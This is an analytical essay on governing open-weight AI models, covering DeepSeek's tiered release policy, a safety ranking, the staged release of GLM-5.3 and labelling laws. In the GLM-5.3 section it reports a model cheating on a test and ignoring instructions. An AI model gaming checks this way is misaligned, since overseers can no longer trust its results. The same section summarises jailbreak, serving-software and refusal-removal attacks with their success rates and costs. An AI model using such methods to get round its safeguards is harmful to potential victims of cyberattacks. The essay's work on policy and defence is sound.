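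DeepSeek now treats its hosted service and its downloadable weights as separate channels. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that each channel needs its own approval, so permission to put a model online doesn't cover releasing its weights. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes separate risk assessments instead. Either way, a committee must approve publishing the weights of the most capable models.

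DeepSeek asks three questions about each area of risk, according to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026): what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A filter on DeepSeek's servers can count as a safeguard for the hosted service, but not for the weights.

DeepSeek therefore tests every model it intends to publish a second time, with the service's guardrails switched off. This is a guardrail-free evaluation. (程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, lists it only among the extra conditions for more capable models, but both 刘 and 赵 report that it applies to all models intended for download.)

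A guardrail-free evaluation tests the model as an honest operator would download it. The trained-in refusals are still there, so the results don't show what the model could do after a criminal modified it. OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss addressed that question, but none of the conditions 程 lists is similar. Refusals can also hide a model's knowledge, as they did in one of OpenAI's biology tests. Concordia AI checked its logs for refusals that might have distorted its ability scores, and DeepSeek would need to do the same or its models could end up in too low a tier.

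The policy has three tiers, L1 to L3. DeepSeek assigns the model a tier for each area of risk by comparing it with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the world's leading models that people can use only through a controlled service.

| Tier | The model's level in one area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment, including guardrail-free tests |
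| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, guardrail-free tests, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a recorded safety margin, and committee approval |

A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy refers to red-line categories from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI also tested one of DeepSeek's models, so its role in writing the framework is relevant to judging its independence.

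For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritises safeguards that still work after release. This favours changing the training data over adding a filter that the next operator can delete. DeepSeek also promises to publish a model card with each release, monitor reports of problems afterwards, and set licence terms that cover the main harms.

The committee must have at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that outside experts may take part when necessary. DeepSeek separates the teams that evaluate models from those that release them, but its own employees still make the final decision. 刘 doubts that companies will always enforce voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

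### An imagined model in three tiers at once

Suppose DeepSeek scores a new model's dangerous abilities from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more danger. The scores are invented, and DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits.

| Area of risk | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 75 | 62 | L2 |
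| Chemical and biological | 55 | 70 | 45 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 58 | 60 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 52 | 30 | L1 |

The new model is the most manipulative of the three, but an overall ranking would make it look like an easy case because its average score of 49 is slightly below the open-weight reference's 51. DeepSeek therefore sets the tiers area by area. An overall ranking could be misleading in the same way for a real model that trails in general ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, estimated that the April version of V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier overall, but that estimate could hide a lead in one area.

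Suppose the hosted version of DeepSeek's model helps with 4% of requests for manipulative messages, and the version without filters helps with 45%. The 4% rate might be low enough for DeepSeek to put the model online fairly soon, since it can also ban accounts on its hosted service. But DeepSeek has to use the 45% rate when deciding whether to release the weights.

The chemical and biological results and the loss-of-control results add no conditions. The cyberattack result requires DeepSeek to analyse how close the model comes to its red lines, strengthen the safeguards, consider releasing the weights in stages, and ask the committee for approval. The manipulation result is the main obstacle because it also requires DeepSeek to show a recorded safety margin. DeepSeek can't release the weights for only some uses, so the strictest tier applies to the whole model.

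If the margin is too small, DeepSeek could offer only the hosted version, or retrain the model and test it again. It could also wait for other models' scores to rise. Suppose that six months later a rival publishes an open-weight model that scores 63 on manipulation, and the best closed model reaches 72. DeepSeek's model, with its score of 60, would then be in L1 for that area, even though its weights and the harm someone could do with them hadn't changed.

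This is the same moving-baseline problem as in the gpt-oss and Inkling releases, but DeepSeek's policy partly addresses it. An L1 model by definition scores below the highest-scoring open-weight model, so it can't raise the baseline. Only L2 and L3 models, which must undergo red-line analysis, can raise it. DeepSeek also intends to record each model's cumulative and marginal contributions to risk. Whether this stops the baseline's slow rise depends on the red lines staying fixed when rivals release higher-scoring models.

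Outsiders will have trouble checking this. DeepSeek promises to put a summary of the evaluations and its reasons for release in each model card, but ChinaTechNews notes that the company doesn't promise to publish the full analysis of the safety margin. METR made a similar complaint about OpenAI's undisclosed thresholds for gpt-oss.

V4 Pro 0813 would probably have been in L1 throughout if DeepSeek had used Concordia AI's comparison models as its references. The large difference guardrails made in Concordia AI's tests would not by itself have moved the model up a tier. This is reasonable if the concern is a criminal who can download a stronger model anyway, but it gives less protection to the customers of a business that installs V4 Pro without noticing that the filters are missing.

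People can also use the model outside DeepSeek's two channels. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, for example, describes a trial service for it. NVIDIA, not DeepSeek, decides which guardrails to run there.

### A safety ranking that leaves out open models' filters

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a ranking the company launched on 1 December 2026. The index measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones on similar subjects. The company tests closed models through their makers' services, with whatever filters those services apply, and tests open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers.

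The index combines five evaluations. Four are versions of public ones, including FORTRESS, the set of harmful prompts from the Inkling results. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth to test whether models still refuse when users try common jailbreaking techniques. The index focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns and omits subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement, such as ideological preference, so it would not penalise a model for answering the political questions that DeepSeek's app suppressed.

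The final score is an average that gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. The choice of what to test can change it a great deal. Suppose two models, one closed and one open, each refuse 80% of harmful requests and answer 97% of harmless ones without any filter. The closed model's maker adds a filter that raises the first figure to 95% but lowers the second to 90%. If refusals count twice as much (an invented weight), the scores are:

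$$\text{open: } \frac{2 \times 80 + 97}{3} \approx 86 \qquad \text{closed: } \frac{2 \times 95 + 90}{3} \approx 93$$

The two models are equally good at refusing, so the whole difference comes from the filter.

Artificial Analysis argues that this choice simulates how a motivated actor could use each model. Such a person can't remove the filter on a closed service and has no reason to install one around an open model. Testing the open model with a guard model would credit it with a safeguard that this person would never run. On this view, the seven-point gap reflects a real difference in what the two releases make possible.

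But the same reasoning should also rule out the open model's refusals, since a motivated actor can remove them or download an uncensored copy. If an uncensored copy refused 2% of harmful requests and answered 99% of harmless ones, it would score about 34. Testing the original weights therefore gives open models too high a score if the user is a determined criminal. The index best fits a user who will try a few jailbreaks but won't look for an uncensored copy.

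For a business choosing a model, the comparison can be unfair in the other direction. Artificial Analysis also wants to help decision-makers choose models for their own uses, and a business might run the open model behind a good filter. If that filter were as effective as the closed model's, the open model would score 93 too. DeepSeek's hosted service also has guardrails that the local test leaves out, and Concordia AI found that these made a large difference. A buyer who reads the ranking as a comparison of finished products could reject an open model for lacking a filter that the buyer had planned to add.

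The comparison is a fair measure of what casual misusers can get from each release, provided readers know how the tests differ. Businesses would learn more from two scores for each open model, one for the weights alone and one with a named guard model. Artificial Analysis would have to use the same guard for every model, or developers could improve their scores by choosing a stricter one.

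## The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI, known in China as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks. During that time, outsiders could use the model only on terms that Z.AI controlled. GLM-5.3 was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model, but not as good as the best closed ones. It would probably have been in the middle tier for cyberattacks under the policy that DeepSeek published more than three months later.

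### From finding flaws to building attacks

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Defenders need to find flaws too, but a model that also builds working exploits does much more of an attacker's job. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained that their main worry about Claude Mythos Preview was its ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine them into a complete one. This was a main reason Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

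Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the whole improvement came from later training. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, hacking ability developed "faster than we expected". The table compares Z.AI's scores with those for Mythos 5, which Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen describe as Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.

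| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-building tasks completed in two hours, out of 869 (ExploitGym) | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| The same tasks in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding flaws. It was still well behind at exploiting them, though that was where it had improved most.

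GLM-5.3 shares its base model with GLM-5.2, which had been public since June. A team with Z.AI's skill and computing power might therefore have trained similar abilities into GLM-5.2. Developers who tested GLM-5.2 for the worst case in June without trying such training would have underestimated what it could become.

### Three stages of access

Z.AI released the model in three stages, according to Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI co-wrote. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then opened wider access, including its API, and finally published the weights. ChinaTechNews names some of the outside testers in *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), including Tsinghua University, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and the security company Qi An Xin. These may have been the vetted partners in the first stage.

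| Stage | Who could use the model | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners | Security teams chosen by Z.AI | The choice of partners and controlled test settings |
| Hosted access | Users of Z.AI's service | No access to sensitive exploit features, and rejection of malicious requests |
| Published weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Trained-in refusals, until someone removes them |

The limits in the second row come from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.AI could keep them on its own service after publishing the weights, but they did not apply to anyone with a private copy. At the launch, Z.AI acknowledged that it would lose control of the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

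Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. OpenAI and Anthropic went further with their most capable hacking models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both companies require organisations to register before using the models, with no end date for the requirement.

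### Anthropic's analysis

On 29 September, about a month after the weights came out, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that Z.AI had released the model "without meaningful safeguards" and had significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that defenders could also benefit.

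Vonk reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (13.7%). If the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.6 percentage points, so this test can't establish which model is better. Vonk also reports results on a second set of 100 tasks, which required taking full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of them, Mythos Preview on 6%, and GLM-5.2 on none.

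An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour of their own time on the work. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

GLM-5.3 refuses most openly harmful requests. Fasano and colleagues tested three ways of getting past these refusals in simulated attacks, with 50 attempts at each. The first needed only a misleading prompt and worked 64% of the time. The second needed control of the software running the model and worked 92% of the time. The third used a version of the model with its refusals removed, which complied every time.

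None of the attacks succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. But an outsider can't use the second and third methods on Claude, because Anthropic controls the software and keeps the weights. So the two companies' safeguards can be compared against the same attack only for the misleading prompt.

The widely repeated figure of $1,200 for removing the model's refusals is an estimate of what an experienced team would spend. Anthropic's attempt cost about $4,400. Afterwards, the model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Even $4,400 is a small expense for a criminal group, and most users wouldn't have to pay it, since other people published modified copies within days of the release.

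Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because, as Vonk notes, it sells access to models whose weights it doesn't release, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Anthropic also ends its analysis by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Z.AI doesn't appear to have published a reply. It had said earlier that it used the two-week delay to finish testing the model and strengthen its safeguards, which Anthropic doesn't mention in its analysis. "Without meaningful safeguards" fairly describes what a determined attacker faces, but it is too harsh for a business whose customers can only type prompts into a chat window. The model will usually refuse if those customers openly ask for help with an attack.

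Organisations that don't compete with Z.AI agree that GLM-5.3 is a large step up. The US government's CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, about four months behind the best American models. CAISI had previously found that the safeguards on the preceding model, GLM-5.2, didn't stop it from helping users develop exploits. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

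The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer, multi-stage attacks. The model completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A single success is a low bar, but an attacker with a private copy can keep trying.

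### Why the threshold should be lower for open weights

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues. Its authors recommend that developers treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. They ask developers to weigh four things together:

- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what oversight people run the model;
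- the threat source, which includes the people who might misuse it;
- the enabling capability, or what the model makes possible once a well-resourced attacker has fine-tuned it;
- societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

Publishing weights makes the first three worse, because the developer can't choose the users, watch them or keep the safeguards in place. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The framework relies on judgement here and has no formula, but a simplified one shows the reasoning. Let $c$ be a model's dangerous ability, $s$ the share of harmful requests that get an answer, and $R$ the exposure a society can absorb. The release is acceptable if:

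$$c \times s \le R$$

Suppose $R$ is 30. If a hosted service answers 40% of harmful requests, its model's ability can be as high as $30/0.4 = 75$. If a modified open-weight model answers nearly every harmful request, the limit is about 30.

Testing a version without refusals already allows for their removal, so also lowering the threshold for that reason would count the same danger twice and be too strict. Tse and colleagues mostly avoid this by applying the lower threshold to the model's ability as released. The gap between hosted and open models also depends on how well the hosted guardrails work. According to the framework, thresholds for open models might rise over time if the people using those models get good at finding threats.

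### Four kinds of actor

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a model by what they can do with it:

- **Ordinary users** don't change the weights and rely on ready-made tools and published jailbreaks.
- **Skilled developers** can modify a model on a single powerful machine with public tools.
- **Professional teams** can retrain the whole model and build agents around it.
- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to the developer's.

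A company that hosts a model can accept some of these people and refuse others, but published weights are available to all of them at once. The more skilled among them can also share uncensored copies with the rest.

The model's size limits this somewhat, because GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and needs data-centre hardware. GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version whose weights Z.AI also published, has 320 billion parameters and is still far too big for a laptop, but it is cheap to use. In another Anthropic test, it turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours with 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.AI's prices, that would have cost $20.40.

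### Green, yellow or red

The framework sorts models into three zones according to the risk that remains after safeguards.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of reported problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, or limit access to vetted or approved users |
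| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing the right form of release, but don't assign it to a zone. The green zone seems wrong for the model at launch. Z.AI itself said it staged the release because of the risk of misuse, in a statement quoted in *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here* (Knight, 2026). The green zone would also require a version without refusals to be broadly acceptable, which is hard to argue given Anthropic's results.

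There is a case for red because GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, almost as often as a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. However, it failed most of Irregular's scenarios and remained behind the best closed models. Yellow fits the evidence best and matches what Z.AI did until the weights came out.

Publishing the weights ended the restrictions that the framework calls for at yellow. If the risk had to fall to green first, something must have changed in two weeks. Better refusals would not have been enough, since they are so easy to remove. Z.AI's tests might have been reassuring, but its model card has no results for a version with the refusals removed, and the framework calls such tests a necessary step. The remaining explanation is resilience, since defenders might have fixed enough software for society to absorb the risk.

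The framework can also be read more loosely, so that yellow affects when a developer publishes a model but not whether it does. It lists "staged or gradual release" among the options for yellow models, and a staged release can end with anyone being able to download the weights. The framework would be clearer if it specified the conditions for starting the last stage. Tse and colleagues do say that if a published model turns out to be red, only people other than its developer can still limit the harm, because nobody can reverse the release.

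### What two weeks could achieve

Z.AI and its partners used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. They rated 1,097 of the flaws medium or high severity, and the oldest dated from 1981. Around the launch, Z.AI had disclosed 53 of the flaws and was keeping the other 2,383 confidential, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Developers usually keep flaws confidential so that maintainers can fix them before attackers find out.

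How much a delay helps depends on its length and on how fast maintainers work. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every $h$ days, the number still open after $t$ days is:

$$2{,}383 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

| Time to fix half the flaws | Still open after two weeks | Still open after six months |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 596 | Almost none |
| 30 days | 1,724 | 37 |
| 90 days | 2,139 | 596 |

Two weeks makes a large difference only if maintainers fix flaws very quickly. The repair times are invented, and the calculation assumes that none of the 2,383 flaws had a fix at launch. Some may have had one, because the partners were finding flaws before then. But users also have to install each fix, and attackers can look for flaws that aren't on the list.

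Defenders had more time than the two weeks Z.AI's delay gave them, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview. About four months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which fits the lag of four to seven months that the UK AI Security Institute had measured for GLM-5.2. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. Z.AI's delay gave organisations outside Glasswing a warning and a date to prepare for. Z.AI also offered to scan software for its maintainers, but a longer delay would have given them more time to act on the results.

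### The defensive case for the weights

Delay also hurts defenders who can't get into a programme like Glasswing. A volunteer who maintains a widely used library may not qualify, and a hospital may not want to send its code or records of an attack to another company. Z.AI summed up the case for giving such defenders the weights by saying that an open world "must also have an open shield". With the weights, they can run the model on machines they control, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 after its July break-in, and adapt it to their own software.

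Hosted access with good vetting could provide some of these benefits without giving criminals the weights. Z.AI could have scanned the library for its maintainer, for example. Only privacy, independence from the provider and freedom from its refusals require the weights. Attackers may also benefit sooner than defenders, because they need only one unpatched flaw, while defenders have to find flaws, fix them and get users to install the fixes.

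Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks the evidence does not yet justify the alarm over GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert considers this a reason not to ban open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and some attacks may have gone unattributed.

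Defenders who run GLM-5.3 need guardrails for their own protection. In separate tests by Irregular, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it breaking the rules of a test to get the right results. A security team that runs such a model on its own network has good reason to keep it in a sandbox and leave the permission prompts on.

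## Laws and licences that ask users to keep safeguards in place

A security team that runs GLM-5.3 has its own reasons to keep a sandbox and permission prompts. Other operators would rather drop a safeguard because it costs money, blocks customers or interferes with what they want to do. They can remove a filter because they control its code, but a court can still fine them if somebody finds out what they did and who they are.

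These laws and licences matter most for firms that trade under their own names. A company that sells an app for making fake nude photographs would want to remove an image filter, but it has customers, a bank account and a business to lose. Someone who removes the filter from a downloaded model at home leaves much less for a regulator to find.

### California's hidden labels

California's AI Transparency Act requires AI-generated media to carry labels, which raise the same problem as filters. The Act dates from 2024 and took effect on 2 August 2026. Eight weeks later, the bill SB 1000 rewrote much of it with immediate effect.

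Under current California law, as reproduced by CalMatters (2026), anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in the state must, as far as is technically feasible, put a hidden label in the images, video and audio it creates or alters. This duty does not cover text or minor changes such as cropping. The label includes the provider, the system and its version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The provider must also offer a free tool for reading the labels or direct people to someone else's.

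The label must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". On a hosted service, the company adds the label before the user receives the picture, so the user might later damage it but can't stop the company from adding it. With a downloaded model, separate software often adds the label after the model has generated the picture. This labelling step is then a wrapper guardrail, and an operator who deletes it gets unlabelled pictures.

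Whether a removable labelling step satisfies the Act depends on the meaning of "technically feasible". On a lenient reading, a developer who publishes weights with the best available labelling code has done what is feasible. On a strict reading, the developer could have kept the model on its own servers, where labelling is easy to enforce, so publishing the weights would break the law. The lenient reading fits the rest of the Act better, because lawmakers included a procedure for licensees who modify a system, which would make little sense if developers could never hand over a system that people can modify.

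The duty used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly users. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) that SB 1000 removed that threshold. A hobbyist who fine-tunes an image model and uploads it for anyone to download may now have the same duties as a large company. The hobbyist could link to another organisation's label reader instead of building one, but the Act requires the link to be easy to find in the system's user interface, and a file of weights has no user interface.

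### When a licensee removes the label

SB 1000 also changed what developers must do about their licensees. The earlier rule, reproduced in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act*, relied on contracts and on revoking licences.

| Situation | Before SB 1000 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| The developer grants a licence | The contract must require the licensee to keep the labelling ability | The developer must notify the licensee of its duties under the Act |
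| The developer learns that a licensee has broken the labelling | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Terminate the licence or send a notice within 72 hours |
| The licensee's duty | Stop using the system once the developer revokes the licence | After a notice, fix the system or stop using it, and report which within 96 hours |
| The licensee doesn't comply | State or local lawyers can ask a court for an order | The developer must report it to the Attorney General |

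Suppose a developer learns at noon on Monday that a named design company has deleted the labelling step from an image model. The developer has until noon on Thursday to act. If it sends a notice at that deadline, the design company has until noon the following Monday to restore the labels or stop using the model, including any copies it made. If no report arrives, the developer must tell the Attorney General.

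The developer could terminate the licence instead, but it would then get less help from the state. The 96-hour deadline applies only after a notice, so the developer would have to rely on its own legal rights to make the company stop.

Nothing happens until the developer knows about the change and can identify who made it. The Act states that developers don't have to monitor or investigate their licensees. This spares them a job that would be impossible with downloaded models, but it also lets a firm delete the labelling step and hear nothing for years. Competitors, former employees and journalists may be more likely than the developer to discover the deletion.

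Open-source developers disagreed about an earlier draft. In June 2026, GitHub joined Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla in asking for changes. They argued that a duty to revoke licences conflicts with open-source licences, which are meant to be permanent so that people can safely build on the software. Kühn (2026), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, replied that GitHub had misunderstood how such licences work, and that the AI systems in dispute weren't free or open-source software. The human rights group WITNESS (2026) found the Conservancy's analysis persuasive.

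The final text avoids most of this conflict by letting the developer send a notice and leave the licence in place. The Act itself then requires the licensee to fix the system or stop using it. Permission from a copyright holder doesn't exempt anyone from other laws, so even a permanent licence wouldn't excuse a design company that ignored the notice.

### Download sites and social networks

A different part of the Act covers websites that offer model weights or source code for download. According to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), from 1 January 2027 such sites may not "knowingly make available" a system that lacks the required labelling. SB 1000 didn't amend this rule but greatly widened its effect by removing the user threshold for developers, so Hugging Face will have to consider a hobbyist's image model as well as a large company's.

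The same weights may produce labelled pictures in one program and unlabelled ones in another, much as some of Stable Diffusion's interfaces ran its image filter and others left it out. The rule is written as if a model either labels its pictures or doesn't. Hugging Face could require uploaders to include labelling code, but it can't make people run it.

The word "knowingly" protects a site that has no reason to suspect a model. It may also discourage the site from testing models, since a failed test would give it the knowledge that makes it liable. A complaint would also give the site that knowledge, particularly if the model's page advertised that it left no labels. The rule could therefore work well against advertised removals but do little about others.

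The penalty under the Act is $5,000 per violation. For developers, each day counts as a separate violation, so thirty days without labels could cost $150,000. The daily rule doesn't mention download sites, so their potential penalties are harder to calculate.

From the same date in January, social networks, search engines and file-sharing sites with more than two million monthly users must check the content they distribute for standard provenance data and show users what they find. They may not knowingly remove the data. A viewer could then learn that a picture came from an AI model even if the person who posted it didn't say so.

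The absence of a label is much less informative. If a social network has 10,000 pictures, of which 3,000 are AI-generated and 2,700 of those are labelled, then 300 of the 7,300 unlabelled pictures are AI-generated, or about 4%. Without labelling, a viewer would have to assume that 30% of all the pictures were AI-generated. Labelling therefore makes the unlabelled pictures look more trustworthy, and people who want to deceive will want their pictures to be unlabelled.

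A label also does little to protect some third parties, even when it stays in place. It can show that a nude photograph is fake, but the person in it may still suffer when classmates share it. An effective filter would have stopped the operator's software from delivering the picture.

### A licence that requires a filter

Black Forest Labs publishes the weights of several of its FLUX image models. Its *Self-Hosted Commercial LicenseTerms* require customers either to "implement and maintain content filtering measures" against unlawful or infringing content or to review images for such content before distributing or displaying them. Its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* contain the same choice.

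Black Forest Labs requires filters in a non-commercial licence too, so the duty applies to people who pay nothing. They can use the company's filters or different ones. They must also disclose that an image is AI-generated where the law requires it, which connects the licence to rules like California's.

A business that deletes a FLUX filter and doesn't review the pictures breaches its licence. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* adds that the company may contact known deployers at random to check that they are using filters or manual review. The model's repository includes filters that check inputs and outputs for explicit material and for content that infringes intellectual property.

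Black Forest Labs can check only the deployers it knows about. It has a record of commercial customers because they pay fees, and anyone who wants to offer the commercial models through an API has to contact the company first. A person who downloads a copy from someone else's repository may never contact the company at all.

The option to review pictures also suits small operators better than large ones. A hobbyist who looks at each picture before sending it to a friend could reasonably claim to meet the duty without a filter. An app that makes thousands of pictures an hour would need far too many reviewers, so a filter is its only practical choice. This division of the burden is sensible because the app's customers could see something they didn't ask for, while the hobbyist has only their own pictures to deal with.

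A licence clause that requires users to keep safeguards in place does little to deter someone making sexual images of children, because that person is already committing a serious crime. It does more to deter a business that is tempted to remove a filter because of false alarms. The business may lose its right to use the model if it removes the filter, and its lawyers can cite the clause when the sales team complains.

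Black Forest Labs still has to decide whether to enforce the licence. A third party harmed by an unfiltered picture didn't sign it and usually can't enforce it. The company may not want a dispute with a paying customer, and every check takes staff time. California's Act has an advantage here because public officials can bring a case without waiting for the developer.

### How restrictions get lost between copies

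Most leading open-weight models have no licence clause requiring users to keep filters in place. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the licences of the top 500 models. Permissive open-source licences covered 61.4% of them. Another 17.8% had custom licences with acceptable-use rules, and Google's Gemma models, which made up 3.4%, had a separate use policy. Together, these custom licences and the Gemma policy restricted the use of only about a fifth of the models.

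Permissive licences are designed to let people use software for anything, so a developer can't simply add a list of banned uses to one. Even with a custom licence, it may be unclear how far the restrictions extend. If someone uses FLUX to make a million pictures and trains a new image model on them, it is debatable whether the new model is a modified version of FLUX. The same question comes up when a program combines several models with different licences.

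Restrictions also disappear as people modify and repackage models. A 2026 audit of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face looked for evidence of use restrictions on the pages of modified models. Someone who uploads a modified model has to state the original's restrictions again, and many people don't. The evidence halved about every 1.31 steps away from the original. If every restriction is visible at the start, the share still visible after $k$ steps is:

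$$2^{-k/1.31}$$

That gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. On Hugging Face, a compressed version of an uncensored copy is already two steps from the developer's model. Beyond seven steps, at least 80% of the modified models had too little public evidence to determine which restrictions applied.

Licence terms are also often lost when someone builds a model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licences from training data through models on Hugging Face to applications on GitHub. Licences designed to prohibit particular uses of AI, such as surveillance, survived only 4.2% of the moves from a model to an application. Permissive licences survived all the way from training data to application in 95.1% of cases, while no type of licence that imposed obligations did so in more than 7%.

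These figures measure how often licence terms go missing, not how often models are used illegally. A developer can put a permissive licence on their application's code while the model inside it keeps its original terms, and a restriction still applies when a web page omits it. But a business that checks only the application's licence may never learn that it was supposed to run a filter.

*Don't Trust the Label* recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub automatically display the licences of a project's sources, so that the information no longer depends on uploaders copying it. This would help honest operators immediately, but an uploader who wanted to escape the restrictions could still hide which model they had started from.

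*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. The paper concludes that licences are often hard to enforce and that access to the weights matters more than the legal terms. One disputed case doesn't show how often companies break licences, but it illustrates how hard it is to enforce an American company's contract against a foreign military.

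### Europe's two codes

The European Union published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with its AI Act. Özcan and colleagues report that the code advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core technical safety measures before release. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, reportedly committed to the code.

Because developers can't easily monitor open-weight models once people have downloaded them, the code encourages developers to concentrate on putting safeguards in place before release, writing clear documentation, and telling the people who build on a model about its risks.

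A developer can publish and document a removable filter before releasing a model, which helps companies that put the model into a product. But for the most capable models, which the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk, the main concern is severe harm on a large scale. If someone could cause that harm by deleting the filter, counting it as a mitigation would make the model look safer than it is. The filter could count only for a hosted service that runs it. DeepSeek already makes this distinction in its voluntary policy.

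Filtering the training data fits the code's emphasis on safeguards before release better, though someone with suitable text can partly undo the filtering.

The EU's other code covers the marking of AI-generated content. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), Kalina Bontcheva, Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess, who chair the working group on marking and detection, say the European rules align with California's and are due to apply from 2 August 2026. They welcome the prospect of better transparency in both places.

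If the rules are similar, developers can use one labelling system for both markets, and a business with European customers has an extra reason to leave it switched on. But when software outside the model adds the label, a person running an image model can delete that step as easily in Berlin as in Los Angeles. A removable label can help a company meet its duties for the pictures it distributes itself, but it is poor evidence that other people's copies of the model will label anything.

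### Whom the rules can reach

Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, in several jurisdictions, which makes it hard to find the right place to intervene. The rules above apply at different stages of this process.

| Rule | Whom it can reach | Who mostly escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| California's labelling duty | Developers, and named firms that modify a model | People who remove labels at home and publish nothing |
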